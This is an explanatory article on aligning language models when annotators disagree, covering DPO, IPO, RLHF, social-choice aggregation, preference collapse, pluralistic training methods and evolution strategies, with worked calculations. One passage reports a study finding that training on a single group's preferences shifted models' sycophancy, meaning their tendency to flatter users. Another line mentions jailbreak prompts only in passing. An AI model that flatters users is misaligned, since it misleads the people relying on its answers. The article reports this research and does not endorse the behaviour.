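# Evolutionary search and direct preference optimisation for aligning language models with contested preferences

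## What does it mean for a preference signal to be contested?

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then align it, which means training it further so that its responses fit what people want. Much of the evidence about what people want comes from comparisons, in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Most developers use these judgments in gradient training, which calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect a score and then adjusts all the parameters at once. Evolutionary methods instead create many variants of a model, score each one, and keep or combine those that score well. Both approaches need a score, which is hard to define when the people whose judgments it is based on want different things.

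### From comparisons to a trained model

The basic unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the one the judge preferred. Annotators often see more than two responses at a time. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which they rank four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking is easily split into pairs. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour to pick a favourite from four candidates, over two to four turns of conversation.

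Nobody can label every response that a model might give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels. It assigns each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption that

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means that about 88% of judges should prefer the higher-scoring response.

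Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to maximise the average reward assigned by the reward model, minus a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of responses, $\pi$, has moved from that of the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\beta$ is low, even a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability from one response to another, so a minor error in the reward model can cause a major change in behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective directly from the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

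The Bradley–Terry formula has terms for the prompt and the response, but none for the annotator. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. This treatment is reasonable if the annotators do share an opinion.

### One instruction, three readings

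Suppose a developer tells annotators to prefer responses that follow the instruction "do not take sides on disputed political questions". Some annotators think this means the model should refuse to discuss such questions (R). Others think it should give both sides equal space (G). A third group thinks it should report the evidence and what conclusion it supports (B), which they don't consider taking a side. If a user asks whether a carbon tax is a good idea, a model that follows R declines to answer, one that follows G gives the case for and against, and one that follows B summarises what studies have found about emissions and costs. An annotator who labels the refusal as better than the balanced answer is correct under R but wrong under G.

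Deployed assistants differ in much the same way. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six of them, randomly assigning the user's political identity. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused every user, while GPT engaged and moved towards the user's view, which fits none of the three readings. Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position with every user. So developers who interpret such an instruction decide both what neutrality requires and which topics count as disputed.

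*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI responses on 20 divisive issues. It defined a response as neutral if it won the highest approval that both sides could share equally. Answers with one short paragraph for each side met that standard most often, and the two sides' average approval of them differed by less than 5%. This is decent evidence for G over one-sided answers. It is weaker evidence against B, because the study chose questions of value ("do you favor carbon taxes?") over questions of fact and had no condition in which the model was told to follow the evidence. It also had no deliberate refusal condition, though it notes that a refusal can be free of slant and still win little approval. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that inaction cannot achieve neutrality either, which would rule out R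 as a safe default.

### Four reasons why labels conflict

If half the labels in a dataset favour the refusal on carbon taxes and half favour the balanced answer, at least three different situations could have produced the split. A fourth problem arises when B is among the options. These cases call for different remedies.

**Random labelling error.** Every annotator reads the instruction as G, but some skim the responses or click the wrong button. More data cures this. If each label is wrong with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, a majority of three labels is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of nine about 2% of the time. (An exactly even tally would mean that the annotators were guessing.)

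Error explains less of the conflict in real datasets than one might expect. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual labels in two datasets with several annotators per pair and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They attribute most of this to individual taste and ambiguous prompts. The largest category was disagreement over response length. Disputes over whether to comply or refuse, the nearest match to R against G, made up only about 5% of the disagreements they examined, so the study is better evidence that disagreement is real than that it is political.

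A preference signal can be contested because groups of annotators stably disagree. For example, half of the annotators may prefer R and half G, and they would give the same labels again next week. Collecting ten times as many labels would measure the split more precisely but would not resolve it. Standard reward models also handle such cases badly. Zhang and colleagues found that these models scored split pairs about as decisively as pairs on which annotators agreed, even after training on every individual label.

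With one comparison per person, an even tally could come from a population that barely cares or from two groups with strong opposing views. Either policy would be acceptable to the indifferent population, but in the divided one either policy fails half the users. Halpern and colleagues show theoretically that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart. A developer can use this data to learn who disagrees with whom, but not to determine whose preferences should prevail.

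**Majority cycles.** Now let annotators compare all three readings, and suppose that they fall into three equal groups:

- People who worry about AI persuasion prefer R to G and G to B.
- People who want open debate prefer G to B and B to R.
- People who dislike false balance prefer B to R and R to G, since they would rather have silence than a misleading tie.

Each person's preferences are consistent, but two thirds of people prefer R to G, two thirds prefer G to B, and two thirds prefer B to R. No reward model can reproduce these majorities, because it would need $r(R) > r(G) > r(B) > r(R)$. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, ties aside, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle like this one.

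In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings over three responses were cyclic. They also prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. Both results assume considerable randomness in the rankings. Real opinions have more structure, so the 6% is not an estimate for any actual panel. When a cycle does exist, collecting more data will confirm it, not remove it.

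**Change over time** can make a preference signal look contested even when annotators agree with each other at any given time. For example, annotators might all have preferred refusals two years ago, when the model kept getting political facts wrong, and all prefer balanced answers now that it has improved. Pooling the labels from both dates would give an even split. Adding more old labels would make the problem worse, while recent, dated labels would fix it until opinion changes again. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, illustrates the stakes with a thought experiment. If the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had built AI and aligned it to the values of their day, its continued use would now hold society to a moral consensus that most people have since abandoned.

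### Does the choice of annotators change the model?

If disagreements between groups are stable, a model should behave differently depending on which group supplied the labels. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts, scoring them from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same response gave different scores in 85.3% of cases, though even a one-point difference counted as disagreement.

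The researchers then trained separate models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and repeated this across seven model architectures of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

| Labels from | Compared with labels from | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters | Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
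| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small, at 3 to 5 percentage points. Agreement on toxicity was also only modest within each group that supplied the training data, so a "conservative model" in this study is already an average over people who disagree.

The treatment of disagreement mattered more than the choice of group. Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untrained model, compared with 0.158 for majority-vote labels and 0.039 when they kept only responses on which all raters agreed. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. That seems right, but averaging the ratings did almost as well (0.229), so preserving separate views may not be what produced the gain. Lower toxicity also does not show that the model reflects each group's opinion. The study compared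 DPO with one other gradient method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which did worse on the same data, but included no evolutionary method.

Two studies differ on whether training on one group's preferences has side effects. Ali and colleagues found no significant spillover. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings left emotional awareness unchanged. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) did find spillover when training models on the most common survey answers of a single demographic group. The models' tendency to flatter or agree with users shifted on unrelated inputs, by an amount that depended on the group. The studies measured different behaviours, so they could both be right, and a developer's choice of annotators may affect more than the opinions a model learns.

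### Should the aggregation be explicit?

Researchers disagree about whether developers should decide openly how to weigh conflicting labels. Freedman argues that they should. In her design, separate reward models represent individual stakeholders and vote on candidate responses under a stated rule, so outsiders can inspect and contest the result. Halpern and colleagues make the related point that a pooled reward model already applies a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it. That rule is close to the Borda count, which ranks options by their average success in pairwise comparisons. Developers who take a majority vote on each pair before training switch to a different rule, often without describing it as a choice.

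Defenders of ordinary RLHF reply that the implicit rule works tolerably well. Much of the argument is about "distortion", the ratio between the best achievable average usefulness and the average usefulness a method delivers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) showed that this ratio can become very large when RLHF is used with varied users. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the problem largely to a mismatch between the responses annotators compared and the responses the model gives before RLHF. When the two match, RLHF can come close to the best possible average, and they find only moderate losses unless the mismatch is extreme. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, add that when each comparison has at most one label, as is common in practice, the reward model gives its top score to the response that wins a majority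 against every other, if one exists.

These replies are good answers to the charge that RLHF breaks down whenever people differ, but they do not answer Freedman. Suppose 60% of users get a benefit of 10 from G and nothing from R, while the other 40% get 10 from R and nothing from G. A model that always follows G delivers an average benefit of 6, the highest available, so it scores perfectly on distortion even though 40% of users never benefit. Xiao and colleagues themselves show that RLHF fails a fairness condition across subgroups, which they call group preference matching.

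Explicit voting makes the value judgement visible but does not remove it. When Freedman tested her system on simulated annotators, the choice of voting rule changed the outcomes substantially. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* also warns that many classical theorems do not carry over directly, because RLHF differs from elections. Still, when labels conflict because people hold different views, good average performance is not enough to justify hiding the rule that combines them.

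### Three possible goals

Much of the disagreement about methods is really disagreement about what the method should produce.

A developer might want one compromise answer that as many people as possible can accept. The standard of equal approval used by Stray and colleagues is one such goal. On carbon taxes it would probably favour G, which people committed to R or B would find tolerable at best.

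The developer might instead want one model to give a range of answers. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish between covering the range of views people hold and matching how common each view is. Under the second approach, if 50% of a city wants many more car-free streets, 30% wants them with exemptions and 20% wants no change, the model's answers follow those shares. In *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) aim for coverage by rewarding diversity as well as usefulness, because plain DPO narrowed the model to a few high-reward responses in their experiments.

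A model can match the overall preference shares and still make serious errors. If one group prefers R to G by 80 to 20 and an equally large group prefers G to R by the same margin, a model that gets the groups backwards still produces R and G equally often. It matches the overall shares perfectly while misrepresenting both groups.

The remaining option is to keep several models, or several small sets of added weights for one model, and let people choose between one that refuses, one that balances and one that reports the evidence. Each is then tested on whether it follows its own reading faithfully, which Wu and Bodhwani call steerable pluralism. A single model can also attempt this, given a suitable prompt. No group has to give up its reading, and a majority cycle no longer matters much because nobody needs a single winner. But somebody still has to decide which model answers which user,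 and users who never learn that there is a choice will get the operator's default.

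## What does DPO learn when annotators disagree?

DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry formula as an ordinary reward model, so it also treats annotators as interchangeable. It converts conflicting labels on a pair of responses into a gap in reward, and the strength of the KL penalty determines how much that gap shifts the model's output probabilities. With only two or three possible responses, simple arithmetic gives the exact result.

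### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the RLHF objective. For a prompt $x$, they look for the policy $\pi$, meaning the distribution of responses, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

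$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This follows from rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$.

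Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. DPO avoids the problem by running the formula backwards. Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\right].$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains only the policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and choose its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

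$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta h)\right], \qquad h=u(y_w)-u(y_l), \qquad u(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The quantity $h$ measures how much further the trained model leans towards the preferred response than the reference model did.

Each training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The weight is large when the model ranks $y_l$ well above $y_w$ and shrinks towards zero as the ranking shifts in favour of $y_w$. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weight. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. Those tests measured average quality, so they provide little evidence about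 how DPO affects a minority of annotators.

The derivation assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices, which it often doesn't. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that even then, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward, provided that a finite best fit exists. So one can predict what DPO will do by fitting the reward first, even if no single reward describes the annotators.

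### What happens to a 60/40 split?

Suppose that 60% of labels prefer a balanced answer on carbon taxes to a refusal, 40% prefer the refusal, and the reference model gives the two equally often. Let $h$ now be the lean towards the balanced answer. The average loss is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(\beta h)-0.4\log\sigma(-\beta h),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\beta h)=0.6$, or $h=\log(1.5)/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the trained model gives the balanced answer 60% of the time, the same as its share of the labels. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the balanced answer gets about 98%. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, describe 0.1 as a common default. At that setting, the 40% who wanted a refusal would get one less than 2% of the time.

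Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, reacts less sharply. Instead of a Bradley–Terry reward, it maximises the probability that annotators prefer the model's response to a randomly drawn comparison response, minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. For a fixed dataset of pairs, this leads to the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

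Each label pulls the model towards a gap of $1/(2\tau)$ in favour of the preferred response. When labels conflict, the average of their targets minimises the squared loss. For a 60/40 split, that average is $(0.6-0.4)/(2\tau)=0.1/\tau$ in favour of the majority response. With $\tau=0.1$, the gap is 1, and the majority response gets about 73% of the two responses' combined probability.

The same formulas give the majority response's share for other splits, again with an even reference model:

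| Labels | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 60% | 51% | 52% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 98% | 60% | 73% | 52% |
| 90/10 | over 99.9% | 90% | 98% | 60% |
| 100/0 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 62% |

A $\beta$ of 0.1 in DPO and a $\tau$ of 0.1 in IPO are not equally strong penalties, because DPO's reward is a log-odds with no upper limit, whereas IPO's is a probability and cannot exceed 1. IPO is also not designed to reproduce the share of annotators who prefer each response. At $\tau=0.25$, it happens to give the majority's choice about 60% when annotators split 60/40, but only 83% when they split 90/10.

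### Why unanimous labels are a problem

If all the labels on a pair agree, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap $h$ grows and never reaches a minimum. The rejected response's probability approaches zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty fails to keep the model near the reference model. The IPO loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap of $1/(2\tau)$.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this with three abstract options and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO moved all the probability to the top option at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference distribution when the penalty was strong. They used a toy problem with three parameters rather than a language model, but it isolates the effect.

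Unanimous labels can hide disagreement. A pair with only one label always looks unanimous, however divided people are about it. With three independent labels per pair, a true 60/40 split still produces three matching labels 28% of the time, and in nearly a quarter of those cases all three favour the minority's choice. In those cases, DPO would push the model without limit towards a response that most people reject.

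Real training is less extreme than this. Developers usually stop before the loss has converged, and a model trained on similar prompts with opposite labels will average over some of the conflict. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF has another safeguard because its separate reward model underfits in practice and never assigns the infinite rewards that unanimous labels imply. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

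### How the majority's first choice can lose

The next example again uses all three readings of the neutrality instruction: refuse (R), give both sides equal space (G) and report the evidence (B). Of five annotators, two rank them R, G, B and three rank them B, R, G, like the people in the majority cycle who dislike false balance. B is the first choice of three of the five annotators, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others.

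The Borda count adds up the votes that each option wins in pairwise comparisons:

| | Against R | Against G | Against B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| G | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

R wins because everyone, including B's supporters, puts it above G.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward ranks options in Borda order when data is unlimited and every pair is equally common. At the best fit, the number of wins the reward model predicts for each option must equal the number the option received, since otherwise a small change in the option's reward would improve the fit. An option's predicted wins rise with its reward, so the option with the most wins must have the highest reward.

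If we solve these conditions for the five annotators, with B's reward fixed at 0, R gets a reward of about 0.31 and G gets about −1.24. This reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer R to B, but only 40% do. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability, the DPO-trained model refuses (R) about 95% of the time and reports the evidence (B) about 5% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the shares are 51% for R, 38% for B and 11% for G.

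IPO also favours R over B, but by a smaller margin. Its reward for an option is the chance that the option beats a randomly drawn response, which is the Borda count on another scale when all responses are equally common. At $\tau=0.1$, IPO gives R 65%, B 33% and G 2%.

The outcome depends on which pairs the developer collects. If the dataset left out the comparisons between R and G, the fitted reward would put B first, and a model trained by DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would report the evidence about 97% of the time, even though no annotator had changed their mind. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also exploit the rule. B's three supporters could get the answer they wanted by falsely marking G as better than R, which would make the Borda totals 6 for B, 5 for G and 4 for R.

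Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested the five-annotator case on a real language model, using red, green and blue as the options. They simulated 2,048 labels, trained a reward model on them, then trained Gemma 2 2B with RLHF to name a favourite colour. The model put nearly all its probability on red, although blue was the Condorcet winner. When they removed green from the options, the model switched to blue. In a separate run with a majority cycle, it settled on an apparently arbitrary colour.

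Their experiment used reinforcement learning, not DPO, but the two methods share an optimum, so DPO should behave the same way if training converges. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose aiming instead for a maximal lottery, which is a distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. They count the online variant of IPO from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) among the methods that approximate one.

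It is less clear how often real datasets behave like this. The Borda result needs many labels on each pair, whereas Xiao, Shi and colleagues' result in favour of the Condorcet winner assumes at most one. A typical dataset falls between the two because it has one label per pair but many very similar prompts.

### Preference collapse

The jump from 60% to 98% is a mild case of preference collapse, in which training converges on a narrow set of behaviours and neglects minority preferences. A small $\beta$ is one cause. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which coined the term "preference collapse", emphasises another, the reference model.

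Their argument follows from the formula for the best policy. With $\beta=1$, the trained model's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by the annotators' odds. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer the balanced answer, but the reference model gives it only 10% of the time and refuses the rest of the time. The odds after training are $1.5\times\frac{1}{9}$, so the balanced answer gets about 14%. If the reference model started at 1%, it would get about 1.5%. The majority loses out in this example because the bias favours whatever the model tended to do before preference training. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would reduce this bias but introduce another distortion by amplifying the majority's lead.

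To test whether reference models are that lopsided, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models' relative probabilities for the two were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that response length is responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its word probabilities and so shrinks exponentially with length. If so, part of the lopsidedness doesn't reflect opinion.

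Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability across responses. Maximising $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y|x)]$ makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which reproduces a 60/40 split exactly and doesn't depend on the reference model. The pure version failed on OPT-1.3B because most possible responses are gibberish. Its perplexity, which is low for fluent text, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. A revised version applies the new rule only to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. It cut the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

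These are decent gains, but they measure agreement with a reward model, not with people. In the five-annotator example, a perfect match to the reward would still make refusal the most common answer, at 51%. The experiments also compared two forms of RLHF, not DPO. The narrowing that Huang and colleagues observed is more direct evidence about DPO.

### Can gradient training handle stable disagreement?

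A gradient method does not have to pool all annotators' labels. Researchers have changed the loss, the number of models and the questions they ask annotators. The studies here compare these changes with plain DPO or other gradient methods, but none compares them with evolutionary search.

When developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can train for the group that the model serves worst. Group-robust DPO minimises

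$$\max_{w}\;\sum_{g} w_g\,\mathbb{E}_{D_g}[\ell_{\text{DPO}}]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D_g$ holds group $g$'s labels and the weights $w_g$ add up to 1 and shift towards whichever group has the highest loss. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of alignment methods, reports that this narrowed the gap in loss between the best-served and worst-served groups by 34% without lowering the average win rate. The figure is second-hand, so it deserves some caution.

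This loss works best when groups care about different prompts or differ in degree. If one group always prefers the balanced answer and the other always prefers the refusal, moving the model towards either response raises the loss for the group that prefers the other. The optimum is $h=0$, so training on these labels leaves the model the same as the reference model. This is true whether the groups are 60% and 40% of the population or 99% and 1%.

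Other methods keep each group's preferences separate during training. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model generates several responses to a prompt and learns from how each one's reward compares with the others'. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) instead compares each response's reward with those from its own preference group, so that a large group doesn't set the standard for a small one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes GDPO, which trains a model to predict which beliefs different groups hold and then to write a response that fits a given belief. The model can then produce both the refusal and the balanced answer, as long as something determines which belief applies.

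The groups that annotators belong to are often unknown. For this case, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, propose EM-DPO, which starts with several copies of the same model, one for each type of annotator. It estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, retrains every copy with DPO on labels weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. They tested it on simulated annotators whose answers followed opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and scored each country with the copy that suited it best.

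EM-DPO made the copies more confident but not much better at predicting what each country wanted. The average reward margin, the gap $\beta h$ on held-out pairs, rose in all four countries. For Britain, the smallest group, it went from 0.61 under plain DPO to 0.85. Accuracy at picking the preferred response rose only from 68.1% to 71.0% for Britain, and it fell from 73.2% to 71.5% for Indonesia.

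When one model must serve everyone, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the copies to minimise the worst group's regret, which is the reward a group loses by not having its own model. The worst regret was 3.18 with plain DPO. With the combined model it was 1.73, for Mexico, and the other three countries had none.

Halpern and colleagues use two comparisons per person to tell a divided population from an indifferent one, but one three-way choice per person can also be enough. Suppose half of annotators give R, G and B rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50/50. If each person instead picks a favourite from all three, the compromise G gets only about 12% of the choices, compared with a third in an indifferent population.

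One test simulated three personalities, two with exactly opposite tastes and a third that differed from both. Three-way choices raised EM-DPO's accuracy on the opposed pair from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for each, while accuracy on the third fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 76% and 77% on the opposed pair, so three-way choices left most of the problem of finding the groups unsolved.

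MixDPO accounts for differences in how strongly people hold their preferences. It learns a distribution of $\beta$ values instead of fixing one, averages the predicted preference over them, and needs no group labels. Imai and colleagues report an aggregate gain of 11.2 points over DPO on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. On PRISM, a dataset from over 1,500 annotators chosen to capture differences in values, MixDPO also improved the average margin across demographic groups. This matters because small education groups tended to have below-average margins under plain DPO, which an overall average concealed.

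MixDPO lets the strength of a preference vary but not its direction, because it still learns one $h$ for each pair of responses. With the starting distribution that Imai and colleagues use for $\beta$, a 60/40 split would still give the majority response about 97%. MixDPO could help a group whose preferences are strong but rare, but it would do little for a group whose preferences the majority directly opposes.

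For reward models, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that the labels may depend on something missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they used. They trained such a model on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without marking which was which, and it detected the conflict between the two criteria. Penalising responses with uncertain scores then made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This method identifies contested responses, but someone still has to decide how the model should handle them.

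All these remedies depend on what the developer asked and whom. As Wu and Bodhwani note, no training method can recover an option that annotators never saw or correct for feedback from an unrepresentative group. If the developer showed annotators only refusals and balanced answers, even dividing them perfectly into groups would not reveal that most of them wanted the evidence.

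## How does evolutionary search train a language model?

Unlike DPO, evolutionary search does not need the gradient of a loss, so it can use any score that a person or a program can supply, including the outcome of a vote.

Every evolutionary method repeats three steps. Variation creates new candidates, usually by adding random noise to a model's parameters. Evaluation gives each candidate a score, called its fitness. Selection determines how much each candidate influences the next round, or generation. On the carbon tax question, for example, noise might make one copy of a model slightly more likely to refuse and another slightly more likely to give both sides. If the panel prefers the second copy's answers, the next generation will be more likely to give both sides.

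In evolutionary search, the fitness score measures a whole model rather than a single response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that the search varies the model before computing the reward, so one score can cover a candidate model's behaviour across many scenarios. A developer could use this to reward a model for giving liberal and conservative users the same answer on abortion, which no single response can demonstrate.

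### The basic algorithm

Evolution strategies (ES) are evolutionary methods for problems whose solution is a list of continuous numbers, such as a model's parameters. Ingo Rechenberg's original version, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. The version that now trains language models combines all the offspring instead. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to every parameter of models with 0.5 to 8 billion of them. Given the current parameters $\theta$, a noise scale $\sigma$, a step size $\alpha$ and a population size $N$, each round goes as follows:

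1. Draw $N$ noise vectors $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_N$. Each has one entry per parameter, and every entry comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Build $N$ candidates, $\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i$.
3. Let each candidate answer a set of prompts, and record its average reward, $R_i$.
4. Convert the rewards to z-scores, $Z_i=(R_i-\mu_R)/\sigma_R$, where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of this round's rewards.
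5. Move the parameters by the weighted average of the noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

6. Discard the candidates and start again from the new $\theta$.

Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every model in their main experiment, which was on arithmetic puzzles: $N=30$, $\sigma=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.0005$.

They also made each candidate answer by greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next word. This removes one source of randomness, so any difference in reward comes from the parameters. But when preferences are contested, it has the drawback of hiding how often a candidate would normally give each answer. Suppose that 60% of a panel approves of a balanced answer and 40% approves of a refusal. A candidate that would normally give the balanced answer 60% of the time and refuse 40% of the time gets the same score as one that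 always gives the balanced answer, because under greedy decoding both give only the balanced answer. Sampling several responses would reveal the mix, but average approval would still be highest for the model that always gives the balanced answer.

### One update by hand

Take a model with only two parameters, currently at (2, 1), where its reward is 0.50. Let $\sigma=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, and suppose that the four noise vectors come out as follows:

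| Noise | Candidate | Reward | z-score | z-score × noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2.1, 1.1) | 0.57 | 1.4 | (1.4, 1.4) |
| (1, −1) | (2.1, 0.9) | 0.51 | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) |
| (−1, 1) | (1.9, 1.1) | 0.49 | −0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) |
| (−1, −1) | (1.9, 0.9) | 0.43 | −1.4 | (1.4, 1.4) |

The rewards have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives the z-scores. The last column adds up to (3.2, 2.4). Dividing this sum by 4 and multiplying by 0.05 gives a step of (0.04, 0.03), so the new parameters are (2.04, 1.03).

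The reward in this example rises by 0.4 for each unit of the first parameter and by 0.3 for each unit of the second, so it increases fastest in the direction (0.4, 0.3). The update moved the parameters in exactly this direction. The worst candidate contributed as much as the best one, because its negative z-score reversed the direction of its noise. The new model has a reward of 0.525 and matches none of the four candidates.

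The answer here came out so neatly because the noise vectors form two mirrored pairs. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used mirrored pairs in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* to make the update less erratic. Qiu and colleagues left them out to keep the algorithm simple, so their individual updates point uphill much less precisely.

Converting rewards to z-scores removes the overall size of the differences between them, so the update would be the same if every difference in the table were a hundred times smaller. A panel with weak preferences can therefore move the model as far in one step as a panel with strong ones, as long as the measurements are precise enough to distinguish the candidates.

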